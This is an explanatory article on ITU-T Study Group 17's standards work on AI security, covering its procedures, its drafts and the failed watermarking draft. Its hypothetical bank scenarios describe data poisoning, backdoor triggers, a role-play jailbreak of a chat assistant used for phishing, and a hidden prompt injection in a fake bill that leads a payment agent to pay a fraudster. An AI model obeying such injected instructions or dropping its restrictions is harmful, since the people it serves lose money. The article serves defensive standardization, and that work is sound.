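# ITU-T Study Group 17 and security standards for artificial intelligence

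## What Study Group 17 is and how it took up AI security

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. One of its three sectors, ITU-T, writes technical standards called Recommendations. ITU's *WTSA-24 Actions* (2025) defines the sector's job as studying "technical, operating and tariff questions" and issuing Recommendations to standardize telecommunications worldwide. Governments belong to it as member states. Companies and other organizations join as Sector Members or, for a lower fee, as Associates of a single study group. Universities have their own membership category.

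ITU-T drafts its standards in study groups, and Study Group 17 (SG17) handles security. Its best-known standard is X.509, which defines the format of the certificates that web browsers check before they trust a site. SG17 also works on digital identity, spam, connected cars and quantum key distribution, so AI is one of many subjects. About 400 people from 54 countries attended each of its plenary meetings in December 2025 and June 2026.

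Every four years, the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) sets each study group's mandate. WTSA Resolution 2, as printed in the draft proceedings of the latest assembly (ITU, 2024), divides the mandate into a general area of responsibility and a set of Questions, which are standing teams with written remits. In *Way forward to SG17 for session 4*, former SG17 chair Youm (2024) gives the group's general area as "to build confidence and security in the use of ICTs" (information and communication technologies).

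### From proposal to Recommendation

One draft, X.2210 on digital watermarking, went through nearly the whole procedure and then failed. Watermarking hides a mark in an image, video or document so that someone can later trace or authenticate it. The draft covers AI-generated content, among many other things.

X.ig-dw began as a member's written contribution to the SG17 meeting of February and March 2024. The meeting accepted it as a work item with three editors and a target date of September 2026 (ITU, 2024). SG17 accepts most proposals, taking up 55 of 65 in December 2025 and 71 of 78 in June 2026. The editors then draft the text within a Question, whose leaders, called rapporteurs, hold further meetings between plenaries. X.ig-dw started in Question 15/17 and later moved to Question 7/17, which covers secure application services.

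Once a text is ready, it takes one of two routes to approval. The slower is the Traditional Approval Process (TAP), for texts that may have policy or regulatory implications. The study group, or one of the working parties into which it groups its Questions, first "determines" the text, meaning that it judges the text ready for governments to consider. SG17 determined the watermarking draft on 11 December 2025. On 13 February 2026 the director of ITU-T's secretariat consulted all member states on it and ten other drafts in ITU's *TSB Circular 104* (2026). For each text, states had until 20 May to authorize SG17 to consider it for approval, or to refuse, giving reasons and outlining changes that would let the work go on. A text proceeds if at least 70% of the states that reply support it, however many don't reply.

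The plenary that follows has a much stricter requirement. Under WTSA Resolution 1, which contains ITU-T's rules of procedure, delegations can approve a text only if none of them opposes it, so a single state can block a text that most others want. A delegation with milder doubts can let the text through and ask for its concern to be noted in the meeting report.

All eleven drafts in the circular except X.2210 passed in June 2026. ITU (2026) gave no reason in its summary of the meeting. A new version of X.2210 was submitted to the meeting, numbered directly before the final versions of three texts that passed, which suggests that the draft got through the consultation but was rejected at the meeting.

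Failure at this stage can end work on a text, though it doesn't always. In March 2024 SG17 postponed approval of two determined drafts on formats for exchanging information about cyber threats, and in June 2026 it dropped both. One of them had carried the number X.1221, which SG17 has since given to an unrelated draft, so an X number doesn't prove that a standard exists. This matters for X.2211, the group's central text on securing AI systems, which SG17 determined in June 2026 but had not yet approved at that point. By contrast, SG17 determined X.1753, on using machine learning to secure data in big data systems, in April 2025 and approved it that December.

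The faster route is the Alternative Approval Process (AAP), for texts without policy or regulatory implications. The study group "consents" to a text, which opens a four-week Last Call for members to comment online. If nobody raises a point of substance, the text becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. Otherwise the editors revise it, and it goes to a further review or back to the study group. SG17 plans to use TAP instead for all twelve Recommendations that its new AI Question started in June 2026, so each can be approved only if no delegation present objects.

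Technical Reports skip all of this. The study group agrees them by itself, without consulting governments, and they set no requirements.

When an SG17 text passes, it becomes a voluntary standard called a Recommendation. Compliance is required only if a national law, a license or a purchase contract makes the Recommendation binding.

### From a workshop to a strategy

SG17's interest in AI goes back at least to a one-day workshop in Geneva on 21 January 2019. The closing panel divided the field into "security by AI, security of AI, security from AI", the last meaning the risks that AI creates. According to the outcome slides published by ITU (2019), the panel advised SG17 to start with terminology, draw up a roadmap from a gap analysis, and minimize duplication with other bodies such as SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. The panel thought the subject was too broad for one Question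 and should be shared among several, with Question 2/17 taking the security framework. Narrower proposals from other sessions included a scale of autonomy for AI systems, modeled on the five levels for self-driving cars, and a work item on using machine learning against unknown threats.

Progress was slow at first. An early result was ITU's Technical Report *Guidelines for security management of using artificial intelligence technology* (2022). The work item that became X.2211 did not begin until the meeting of August and September 2023, and it took nearly three years to reach determination.

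Generative AI sped up this work. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, SG17 began to settle a list of sixteen emerging topics for its next four-year period, including the consequences of generative AI. On 19 February 2024 it held a workshop on the subject, which more than 270 people attended. Heung Youl Youm, a professor at Soonchunhyang University in South Korea and then SG17's chair, closed by recommending that the group identify the gaps before starting new texts, study privacy and trustworthiness along with security, and set up a joint group with other standards bodies to avoid duplicate work. Much of this repeats the advice of 2019, which suggests there had been little progress in the five years between.

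The plenary that opened the next day created a correspondence group on AI security, a team that works between meetings, mostly by e-mail and online calls. It also accepted new work items on generative AI services, training data annotation and federated learning, a method in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. By the end of 2024 the correspondence group had produced ITU's *Draft CG-AISEC Deliverable "Artificial intelligence security strategies and standardization landscapes"* (2025).

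WTSA-24, the assembly held in New Delhi in October 2024, set the mandates for 2025 to 2028. It adopted a new Resolution 101 on AI standardization, which, judging by its title, concerns ITU-T as a whole rather than SG17 in particular. In Action 10, the assembly specifically instructed SG17 to continue its work on standards for identity management and verifiable credentials. SG17 entered the new period with a new chair, Arnaud Taddei of the technology company Broadcom, but without a Question devoted to AI.

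Youm had expected Question 7/17 to take on generative AI, and it did so at the first plenary of the period, in April 2025. ITU (2025) lists fourteen work items that Question 7/17 opened there, ten of which dealt with AI, on subjects ranging from AI agents to attacks on language models. The plenary also relaunched the correspondence group to write a strategy. ITU's *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2026), a letter to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the strategy's purpose as to "position SG17 as the lead Study Group for AI security within ITU-T", which suggests that SG17 did not yet hold that position securely.

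AI agents became a topic in the strategy through a workshop on 11 July 2025, during ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. In ITU's *LS on SG17 AI For Good AI Security Workshop Report and Presentations* (2025), SG17 described the subject as having emerged only since December 2024. SG17 fed the workshop's report directly into the correspondence group's work.

SG17 agreed the resulting Technical Report, XSTR.AISec, in December 2025 and closed the correspondence group at the same meeting. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* lists the report's contents as strategic objectives, a value proposition, an analysis of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, directions with practical actions, and recommendations. The report is a plan for the committee's work, so engineers will need to look elsewhere for guidance on securing a model. The meeting summary uses "strategy" in the report's title,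 but the agreed text is titled *Artificial intelligence security standardization overview* (ITU, 2025). Only people with ITU member accounts can open that text, but a draft is public, and SG17 sent it to the IETF for comment in January 2026.

### A Question for AI

The December 2025 meeting also proposed a new Question 16/17, "Artificial intelligence (AI) security", which needed approval from outside the study group. ITU-T's advisory group adopted the text at its meeting of 26 to 30 January 2026, the secretariat consulted member states from 3 February, and all the replies were favorable, as ITU's *TSB Circular 133* (2026) reported on 27 April. SG17 dates the Question's creation slightly earlier, to its virtual plenary of 9 April, in ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). South Korea's science ministry also dates it to the April plenary and says the Question reflects a scope that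 South Korea proposed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Secures Leadership in International Standards for AI and 6G Security*.

At the June 2026 plenary, Question 16/17 opened 18 new work items, more than any other Question. It also had three determined texts, including X.2211.

Three co-rapporteurs lead it: Oscar Avellaneda, Xiongwei Jia and Jae Hoon Nah. Naying Hu, Keundug Park, Takeshi Takahashi and Marcos Tzannes are associate rapporteurs. ITU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security* page doesn't list their employers, but e-mail addresses in SG17's letters to the IETF indicate some affiliations. Jia's address is at the operator China Unicom, and Hu's is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Nah's address, in ITU's *LS on SG17 new work item XSTR.sem-AIA* (2026), is at ETRI, South Korea's state institute for electronics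 and telecommunications research.

SG17 now has a dedicated Question for AI security, but it has only partly abandoned the 2019 advice to spread AI work across its Questions. The new team's remit excludes from its threat models any risks specific to big data, cloud computing, identity management, communication networks and distributed ledgers, which other Questions handle. In June 2026 SG17 counted 25 work items on AI agents alone, in five Questions.

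### The four dimensions

The remit of Question 16/17 divides AI security into four "complementary dimensions". The 2019 panel had three categories, and the April 2025 entry for ITU's strategy report, *Artificial intelligence security standardization strategies* (2025), had two: security for AI and security by AI. The table pairs each of the four current dimensions with a work item that matches it by subject. Two of these work items belong to Question 7/17.

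| Dimension | What it covers | Example, with status as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of AI | Protecting AI systems from poisoned training data, adversarial inputs and unauthorized access | X.2212, on federated machine learning: determined June 2026 (Question 16/17) |
| Security through AI | Using AI to detect threats, respond to them and assess risk | X.gavd-mas, on finding flaws in applications with a team of AI agents: draft, begun December 2025 (Question 7/17) |
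| Security against AI misuse and abuse | Countering criminals and other adversaries who exploit AI | X.sem-ddm, on testing models that detect deepfakes: draft, begun June 2026 (Question 16/17) |
| Security in AI-enabled applications | Risks that appear or grow when a sector such as health care or finance adopts AI | X.srm-AIphs, on AI agents in public health services: draft, begun June 2026 (Question 7/17) |

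A real incident can fall under several of these dimensions at once. Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant for its customers. A fraudster uses an elaborate role-play to get the assistant to drop its restrictions and write a payment request in the bank's style, then sends the request to a few thousand people. This is a matter of security of AI, because a hostile input defeated the model's safeguards, and also of misuse, because the fraudster used AI for phishing. The fourth dimension applies too, because the remit names finance as a sector. If the bank's fraud monitoring uses machine learning to catch the messages, the incident also involves security through AI.

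Small changes to the story change the kind of problem it describes. If the fraudster merely asks the assistant for a polite payment reminder and gets one, the fraudster has misused a service that worked as intended, without attacking it. Making the system more resistant to hostile inputs would do little good. If the fraudster instead runs a freely available model on a home computer, the bank's assistant is not involved, and the defense depends on mail filters, telephone operators and the people who receive the messages.

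The dimensions overlap because the first three sort incidents by whether AI is the target, the defender's tool or the attacker's tool, while the fourth sorts them by where they happen. An incident in a hospital or a bank therefore falls under the fourth and at least one of the others. The list works fairly well as a checklist, since each heading points to different people who could do something about the fraud.

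The remit is riskier as a way to divide up drafting, because it puts controls on a model's attack surface, countermeasures against AI-driven phishing, and guidance for critical sectors under three separate tasks. Three sets of editors could end up writing requirements for the same assistant's input filter. A bank that hosts its assistant in the cloud might also need a fourth text, X.sr-aicp, which covers the security of AI cloud platforms. SG17 began work on it in December 2025 and assigned it to Question 8/17.

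## Protecting AI models and generative AI services from attack

### The main attacks

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts false or misleading examples into a model's training data. ITU's *Security threat analysis for artificial intelligence of things on devices* (2025) lists several variants. Label poisoning attaches wrong labels to some examples, for instance during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. Feature poisoning changes particular attributes of the examples themselves. Either way, the damage lasts until someone corrects or retrains the model.

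A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, often by poisoning its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a sticker on a road sign. Ordinary testing rarely finds a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger.

Adversarial examples work on a finished model and require no access to its training data. The attacker changes an input slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it.

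An attacker can steal a model by copying its file or, without the file, by model extraction. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries to a service that runs the model and trains a similar model on the answers.

In membership inference, the attacker queries a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. This often works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. If a clinic trained a model only on HIV patients, anyone who learns that a neighbor's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbor has HIV. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's answers to reconstruct parts of the training data.

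Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. An attacker can hide an instruction in an e-mail or a web page, and a model summarizing the text may carry out the instruction. In a related attack, jailbreaking, the user gets a model to drop its restrictions, as the fraudster did by using role-play on the bank's chat assistant.

### The 2022 Technical Report

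SG17's early Technical Report on managing such threats, XSTR-SEC-AI, dates from May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, and does not mention prompt injection. It divides the life of an AI product into four phases: design and manufacturing, deployment and application, maintenance and upgrading, and abandonment and destruction.

A table lists the sources and forms of threats in each phase. Of its 24 entries, 21 are in the first two phases. The design entries include poisoned training data, backdoors and vulnerable code, and the deployment entries include adversarial examples, model theft and membership inference. The last phase has one entry, the leakage of personal data after incomplete destruction. Several entries, such as biased or unexplainable decisions, involve no attacker. They are included because the report's objectives cover fairness and explainability as well as security.

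The English can be puzzling. Several terms look like literal translations from Chinese, in which the same word can mean "reasoning" and "inference".

| Term in XSTR-SEC-AI | Usual term or likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Member reasoning attack | Membership inference |
| Reverse data recovery | Model inversion |
| Model stealing attack | Model theft, especially by extraction |
| Countermeasure sample attack | Attack with adversarial examples |
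| Model feedback misdirection | Probably poisoning through the user feedback from which a deployed model keeps learning |
| Service security fusing | A kind of circuit breaker, which changes how the system decides depending on the model's confidence |
| Fuzzy testing | Fuzzing, which means feeding software malformed inputs to find flaws |

The defenses fall into four groups according to what they protect. Service security protects the running service, for example by limiting how often a user can query it, which hinders both model extraction and membership inference. Algorithm security aims to make the model itself more robust, fairer and easier to interpret. Data security includes encryption, records of where data came from, and the removal of bad data. Platform security covers the underlying machine-learning software, which engineers can check through code audits and fuzzing.

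Most defenses get only a sentence or two. The entry on detecting backdoors explains why this is "very challenging" but gives no method. Another entry recommends checking a model file's format, size, parameter range and network structure before loading it, to keep out malicious models. These checks would catch a malformed file, but a model with a backdoor can pass them all because the backdoor can be in parameter values that look ordinary.

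### A poisoned data set, step by step

Suppose the bank trains its fraud filter on a million messages that customers have marked as fraudulent or genuine. A gang that controls a few accounts submits 500 scam messages that contain the same odd phrase and marks them as genuine. If the attack succeeds, the filter will let through later scams that contain the phrase.

XSTR-SEC-AI lists backdoor attacks under two phases. Data poisoning and planting the backdoor are design-phase threats, which ITU attributes to "infrastructure imperfection". Using the backdoor later is a deployment-phase threat. Engineers can look up the defenses for both.

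One is tracing, in which the bank can attach a hidden label to each message recording its source, provider, collection time and hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message). Once the bank suspects the gang, it can use the labels to find the rest of the gang's messages. The hash doesn't help, because nobody altered the messages after the gang sent them.

The most direct defense is to detect and delete abnormal data, which the report says includes poisoned data and one other kind. How well this works depends on the detection threshold the engineer chooses. A detector that catches 90% of the poisoned messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would delete 450 of the gang's messages and about 10,000 unpoisoned ones. Some of those 10,000 would be rare frauds, which are the most important examples for training the filter. The 50 remaining poisoned messages might be enough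 to keep the backdoor working, and the bank would have to test for that without knowing the phrase.

ITU also suggests limiting how much data any one user can contribute. With a limit of five messages per customer, the gang would need 100 accounts to submit its 500 messages. The report doesn't specify a limit, and a strict one would discard good data from customers who receive a lot of scams. ITU also suggests running several models side by side, so that one faulty model can't determine the result alone. This helps only if the bank trained the models on different data.

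The bank will also need to retrain its filter often because fraud keeps changing, and the gang can try again each time. But the table in XSTR-SEC-AI lists data cleaning only for the design phase, not for maintenance, so an engineer who followed it literally would clean the first training set and none of the later ones.

### Three drafts awaiting approval

SG17 has since written three draft Recommendations on protecting AI systems: X.2211 on AI systems in general, X.2212 on federated learning and X.2213 on generative AI services. It determined all three in 2026 but apparently had not approved any of them by late November.

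The evidence for this is mostly that ITU has not announced an approval. ITU's *Circulars*, last updated on 26 November 2026, lists the June consultation of member states on the three drafts but no approval of them. ITU had announced the June plenary's approvals only eight days after that meeting ended. SG17 also met online on 8 October, according to ITU's *Reports*. A week later, ITU's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), the work-program entry for X.2211, still gave the draft's status as "Determined". The earliest the drafts could pass is probably the next full plenary, due to start in Geneva on 20 January 2027.

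| Draft | Supporting members | Registered | Determined | Status and date of the draft's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X.2211 | Republic of Korea, Soonchunhyang University, ETRI, Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) | 20 September 2023 | 10 June 2026 | Determined, 15 October 2026 |
| X.2212 | China Information Communication Technologies Group, China Unicom, China Telecom | 11 March 2024 | 10 June 2026 | Determined, 26 June 2026 |
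| X.2213 | China, Alibaba, China Unicom, Soonchunhyang University | 11 March 2024 | 2 April or 10 June 2026 (official records differ) | Determined, 26 June 2026 |

ITU (2026) restricts the full text of X.2211 and the other two to people with member accounts. Everyone else has to rely on the official summaries, which are about a paragraph long.

X.2211 has the widest scope. ITU presents it as a comprehensive set of requirements for any organization involved in the life cycle of an AI system. The life cycle is adapted from the OECD's and has six stages: planning, data preparation, model design, model training or development, deployment, and a final stage of operation, monitoring and maintenance. The requirements are meant to be more detailed than the high-level advice in ISO/IEC 27090. Youm, SG17's former chair, is one of the five editors.

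X.2211 differs from the 2022 report, XSTR-SEC-AI, in two ways that would matter to the bank. It gives data preparation its own stage, and it sets requirements, whereas XSTR-SEC-AI mostly describes what an organization "could" do. But the public summary doesn't include the requirements or name any attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether X.2211 answers any of the bank's questions about thresholds and limits. The names of the six stages don't mention disposal, which was a separate phase in 2022, though the draft may cover it elsewhere.

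X.2212 deals with the attacks made possible by federated learning, a technique that XSTR-SEC-AI recommends as a defense for private data. Suppose several banks want a shared fraud filter but can't hand over their customers' data. A coordinator sends each bank the current model. Each bank trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changed parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The coordinator combines these into a new model, and the cycle repeats.

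ITU's *Security requirements and measures of federated machine learning* (2024) traces these attacks to sharing parameters and combining models. Its example is free riding, in which a participant receives the shared model but contributes little or nothing to it. An older version, from September 2024, also covers weaknesses in the coordinator, eavesdropping and model poisoning during training, and membership inference once the model is in use. In federated learning, model poisoning usually means that a participant sends back corrupted parameters.

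Federated learning makes poisoning harder to deal with. The coordinator never sees the messages, so it can't delete suspicious ones and has to judge each bank's contribution from the parameters alone. If the banks also encrypt their contributions so that the coordinator sees only the total, it becomes difficult to judge them individually. A useful standard would need to address this conflict between privacy and checking contributions, but the summary doesn't describe the draft's security measures.

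X.2213 covers services built on generative AI, and Question 7/17 is responsible for it. ITU's *Security guidelines for generative artificial intelligence application service* (2024) separates risks that all AI systems share, such as threats to data and models, from risks specific to generative services. Its examples of specific risks are prompt injection, jailbreaking, hallucinations, supply chain attacks, and attacks on APIs, the interfaces through which other software calls a service. Hallucinations, in which a model produces false statements, can occur without an attacker, and ordinary software also suffers attacks on its APIs and suppliers. Prompt injection and jailbreaking are the new problems, and they are hard to write guidelines for because nothing in a piece of text reliably marks it as an instruction or as data.

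SG17 has begun narrower texts on some of these subjects. It took up attacks on language models in April 2025. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2025) of the December meeting lists a new text, X.LLMCC, on protecting language models' data with confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed-off part of a processor. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) records that SG17 started X.sg-rag, on retrieval-augmented generation, in June 2026. In this technique, a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, so an attacker who can edit the documents can use them for prompt injection.

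Another draft, X.sg-GenAId, was under study in January 2026 and is due in October 2027. ITU's *Security Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Life Cycle* (2025) divides the data life cycle into seven stages, ending with decommissioning. X.2212 describes a life cycle with three typical stages. Unless SG17 aligns these texts, a company that sorted its controls by the four phases of 2022 would have to sort them again for each newer text.

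### Measuring security

The bank would also want to know how secure its filter is. ITU's XSTR-SEC-AI suggests simulating unusual conditions and attacks to test a model's robustness, and staging data theft or membership inference to test for leaks. Assessments of a model's interpretability still depend mainly on "subjective observation". The report sets no pass mark for any of these tests.

On 11 December 2025, SG17 agreed XSTR.se-AI, a Technical Report on security evaluation. It had registered the work in March 2024, with support from China, Alibaba, China Mobile and Soonchunhyang University. ITU's *Security Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Technology in ICT* (2024) gives the lack of unified standards and clear assessment methods as the reason for the work. The framework covers data, model and environment, with indicators and evaluation methods for each. ITU's outline does not list the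 indicators. For the bank's filter, they might include the share of training messages with a known source, the rate at which slightly altered scams get through, and the number of unpatched flaws in the software that runs the filter.

X.seg-AI, a Recommendation with the same three dimensions, is due in the first quarter of 2028. SG17 registered it on 2 April 2026 with support from China Mobile, Alibaba and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and it was still under study on 10 June. The summary in ITU's *Security evaluation guidelines for Artificial Intelligence technology in ICT* (2026) is nearly identical to the one for XSTR.se-AI, including the statement that no unified standard exists, and two editors worked on both. The Technical Report was therefore probably, in effect, a first version of the Recommendation.

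SG17 has also agreed guidelines for security benchmarks for foundation models, XSTR.AI-GSB. Developers train these models on broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks. CAICT and China Mobile submitted ITU's *Proposal on draft new work item Technical Report XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025) in November 2025. SG17 accepted the proposal that December and agreed the finished report in June 2026, which is very fast by its standards. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Its weakness in security is that developers can tune a model to known tests, while attackers can try something else. The official listings don't show whether the guidelines address this.

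ITU-T already has a Recommendation in force on assessing foundation models, F.748.77, though it is outside SG17's X series. It is meant to make the models' capabilities and performance measurable, according to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). It dates from December 2025, about two years before X.seg-AI is due.

### AI in connected devices

XSTR.saAIoT, a Technical Report that SG17 agreed on 11 December 2025, analyses threats to the "artificial intelligence of things", meaning connected devices such as cameras, door locks and industrial sensors that use AI. Most of these devices have little computing power, so they run a small model while a nearby "edge" computer processes data from many devices and a distant cloud service trains the models. ITU makes service providers and developers responsible for the security of users.

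The report sorts threats into five layers: hardware, system, data, network and application. It is most useful on the consequences of having to use small models. To fit a model onto a device, developers remove some of its parameters or store them with less precision, which may make it less accurate and easier to fool with adversarial examples. The device also has to download its model over a network, where an attacker can intercept and steal it. If the download fails or delivers an outdated version, the device may keep using an old model. Model traffic also makes it harder to recognize a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with data, because normal traffic is already heavy and irregular.

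The main example in the hardware layer is an attack on a power grid. An attacker applies a strong magnetic field to a current sensor, the AI model miscalculates the load, and the system cuts the power. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the reading is already false when the sensor transmits it. ITU treats this as a problem specific to AI and claims that ordinary connected devices only need to guard against data tampering. That is doubtful, since a simple rule that cuts the power above a certain current would fail in the same way.

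The layers are not very clearly separated either. ITU describes the system layer as completely isolated from external nodes, but its example is an attacker who intercepts and changes commands to traffic lights, which is an attack on communication. ITU also counts missing data, duplicate records and poor scheduling between processors as threats, though these are usually engineering faults. A company could use the report as a list of things that might go wrong, but it would have to work out which of them an attacker can cause.

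XSTR.saAIoT contains no systematic set of countermeasures. SG17 has apparently left those to X.sgAIoT, a draft Recommendation with security guidelines for the same devices, which Question 7/17 began in June 2026.

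## AI as a defensive tool, as a means of attack and as an autonomous agent

When someone attacks an AI system, the defender usually owns the system and can change its training data, code or access rules. Much of SG17's other AI work deals with cases where the defender lacks that control or it doesn't help. A fraud filter can be secure against attack and still miss most frauds. A criminal's model may run on the criminal's computer, where the defender can't change it. An AI agent can spend money in ways its owner never intended, even if nobody has tampered with it.

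### Using AI to protect data

SG17 approved X.1753, on machine learning for data security, on 11 December 2025 after three and a half years of work, and it is now in force. ITU's *Guidelines for data security using machine learning in big data infrastructure* (2025) names China Telecom and China Unicom as its supporters. ITU applies the term "big data infrastructure" to the systems an organization uses to collect, store, process and manage very large amounts of data.

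The original problem was that security rules are usually static, while data keeps moving. ITU's 2022 entry of the same title, last updated in September 2024, describes a draft with a four-step reference model: monitoring, analysis, early warning and response. The summary of the approved text mentions threats, scenarios and guidelines, but not a reference model.

CADE's *ITU standard outlines how machine learning can strengthen data security*, an article from a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the standard's guidance in more detail. Machine learning can find and classify sensitive data, detect unauthorized access, monitor activity and adjust security settings as risks change. Its uses include authentication, access control, auditing, backup and secure deletion. Operators should comply with the law, keep their data reliable, avoid biased outcomes and use systems that can explain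 their decisions.

An example illustrates the four steps of the 2024 draft. Suppose an analyst at a bank opens about 200 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 50. The bank's software logs who opens which records and when (monitoring). A model compares each day's log with the analyst's past behavior (analysis). One night a thief with the analyst's password opens 4,000 records. That is 76 standard deviations above the average, so the system raises an alarm (early warning) and suspends the account until someone has spoken to the analyst (response). A fixed limit of 5,000 records a day, which some departments might need, would have missed the theft.

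A thief who opens only 300 records a day is harder to catch, because that is just two standard deviations above the average, but can still take 40,000 extra records in 400 working days. If daily counts follow a bell curve, an alarm set at three standard deviations gives the bank about seven false alarms a day. Lowering the threshold to two raises that to about 114, which may be more than its staff can investigate. A model that keeps learning from recent logs could also come to treat 300 as normal, in which case the thief would in effect have poisoned its training data.

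The principles that CADE lists are relevant to this example. A model trained mostly on activity during office hours would flag night-shift workers too often, and an analyst whose account has been suspended should be able to learn why. But the principles are general, and the bank would still have to choose its own threshold.

In June 2026, SG17 approved two more standards that involve AI in defense. X.1651 covers automated responses to security incidents in cloud computing, where ITU expects AI to help analyze threats. X.1910 covers cases where an automated fraud detection system lacks the information to reach a decision and contacts the user by phone, text message or online to ask questions. If a customer suddenly sends €6,000 to a new account, asking who requested the payment might reveal a scam. But fraudsters also phone people and pretend to be the bank, so customers would need a way to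 recognize a real call. ITU's summary of X.1910 lists a reduced "recall rate" among the benefits. Recall normally means the share of frauds that a system catches, so the intended benefit is probably fewer false alarms.

### Checking apps, software and networks

X.2214 is a draft on using AI to check whether an app handles data in line with its privacy policy. An SG17 working party determined it on 2 April 2026, and it went to member states in June as part of the same consultation as X.2211. ITU had not announced its approval by late November.

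A flashlight app's privacy policy might say that the app collects no location data. A language model could turn the policy into a list of the data that the app may collect and the companies that may receive it. Other software would record what the app actually sends, and comparing the two would reveal any location data sent to an advertiser. The draft's title includes the term "reference architecture", which normally means a description of the parts of such a system and how they connect. Such a tool would work best on precise policies. Almost anything an app does is consistent with a policy that says the company "may share information with partners", so apps with the vaguest policies could get the best results.

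Two other items are at an earlier stage. One is X.gavd-mas, the draft on using a team of AI agents to find flaws in applications. For example, one agent might read the code and point out a possible flaw, while another tries to confirm it in a test environment. The other is XSTR.AIS-IMT2030, a planned Technical Report on AI-enabled security for 6G networks, which ITU calls IMT-2030. SG17 registered the report in April 2026.

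ITU's *Benefits and challenges of AI-enabled security for IMT-2030 networks* gives the reasons for the 6G report. Security data in today's networks is scattered, policies are rigid, and much of the work is manual. AI could combine the data and respond faster, but it has to meet the functional and performance requirements of telecommunications networks. The report will cover use cases, possible requirements, the maturity of the technology and sample solutions. It is meant to help operators decide whether and how to adopt AI-enabled security. Its supporters are China Mobile, China Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE, the state institute CAICT and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications.

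### AI in the attacker's hands

A tool that finds vulnerabilities is as useful to attackers as to defenders. In June 2026, SG17 started work on a Technical Report, XSTR.OCC-LLM, titled "Prospective assessment of the offensive cyber capabilities of LLMs" (large language models). Evaluators generally measure these capabilities by giving a model tasks in an isolated test network and recording how many it completes and how much human help it needs. Developers can use the results to decide whether to release a model, and defenders can use them to prepare. But results for one model go out of date when a stronger one appears. Since SG17 takes years to complete many of its texts, it would be more useful for the report to describe an assessment method than to rank models.

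India's telecommunications department is responsible for much of the work on misuse. ITU's *Contributions* (2026), a list of documents for the September 2026 meeting in Chongqing, includes the department's revised text for X.SSDHN-AI-Atk. This draft deals with AI-generated attacks on software-defined networks, in which central software controls the equipment. A network operator often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a phishing message or malicious code. In practice, AI mostly affects how many attacks arrive and how quickly they change, so guidelines that cover only the attacks' origin would not help much.

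India also proposed X.SG-DP, on verifying AI-generated data through its provenance, a record of where it came from. Detectors instead look for traces that a generator has left in a picture or a text. Provenance can give a firmer answer when a record exists, but a fraudster who makes a fake video has no reason to attach one, so SG17 has a use for both approaches. Another Technical Report begun in June 2026, XSTR.llmp-tip, concerns provenance at the level of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time.

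For X.sem-ddm, the draft on testing deepfake detectors, the choice of test videos will matter a lot. Suppose a detector recognizes 99% of the fakes from older generators and 60% of those from a new one. If nine tenths of the fakes in the test come from older generators, the detector scores about 95%. A bank that relied on this score would miss about 40% of the fakes if a fraudster used the new generator. A good methodology would report results separately for each generator, include generators that the detector's developers had never seen, and measure how often the detector flags real videos as fake.

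### The watermarking draft that failed

Watermarking could support provenance because the mark is in the content itself. A streaming company can hide a different mark in each subscriber's copy of a film. If a pirated copy appears, the company reads the mark and identifies the account it came from. The maker of an image generator could instead put the same mark in every picture, so that anyone with the right software can recognize the picture as AI-generated. But cropping, compression and editing can damage the mark. A stronger mark may become visible, and a mark that carries more information is usually easier to destroy.

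X.2210 was meant to guide organizations through these choices. ITU's *Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking* lists Alibaba, Ant Group and China Mobile as supporters. The draft covers setting objectives, choosing an algorithm and offering watermarking as a service, for material ranging from documents and databases to live video and AI-generated content.

ITU has not published the objections that stopped the draft in June 2026. *TSB Circular 142* (2026), the formal notice to governments, records only "Not approved". The editors tried to save the draft. According to *6th Revised baseline text for X.2210 (ex X.ig-dw)* (2026), they posted a version on 31 May and revised it on 4 and 5 June, probably in response to comments at the meeting. Only members can open these versions. The draft combined many kinds of content, which gave delegations plenty to disagree about, but the dispute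 could equally have been commercial or political.

The draft may come back, since ITU did not list it among the work items that SG17 discontinued in June, but by late November ITU had not announced a new consultation on it. SG17 still has no approved version of these guidelines, even though X.2210 was further along than most of its work on AI misuse.

### Why agents raise new questions

An agent can be an attacker's target or tool, like any other AI system. It also acts for somebody else, which is new and raises questions of identity, delegated authority and accountability. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay the household bills, and the agent asks the bank to pay €400 to the electricity company. The bank has to know which agent is making the request, whether the customer has authorized it to make this payment, and who will bear the loss if something goes wrong.

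It is better to give the agent its own identity and a limited permission, for example to pay bills of up to €500 each until the end of the year, than to give it the customer's password. Sharing the password is simpler, but then the bank can't tell the agent from the customer, and the agent can do everything the customer can. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second one should get no more authority than the first. The bank also needs a record that connects each payment to the agent that requested it and the person who gave permission.

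Suppose a fake electricity bill contains a hidden instruction to send €480 to a fraudster, and the agent obeys it. This attack is called prompt injection, and the payment still passes the checks on identity and the spending limit. ITU therefore treats identity as insufficient in its terms of reference for a new group on agents, and asks "whether, and under what conditions, that entity should be trusted to act".

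SG17 began many drafts on agents in June 2026. The table shows five of them.

| Draft | Subject | Question | Planned approval route |
|---|---|---|---|
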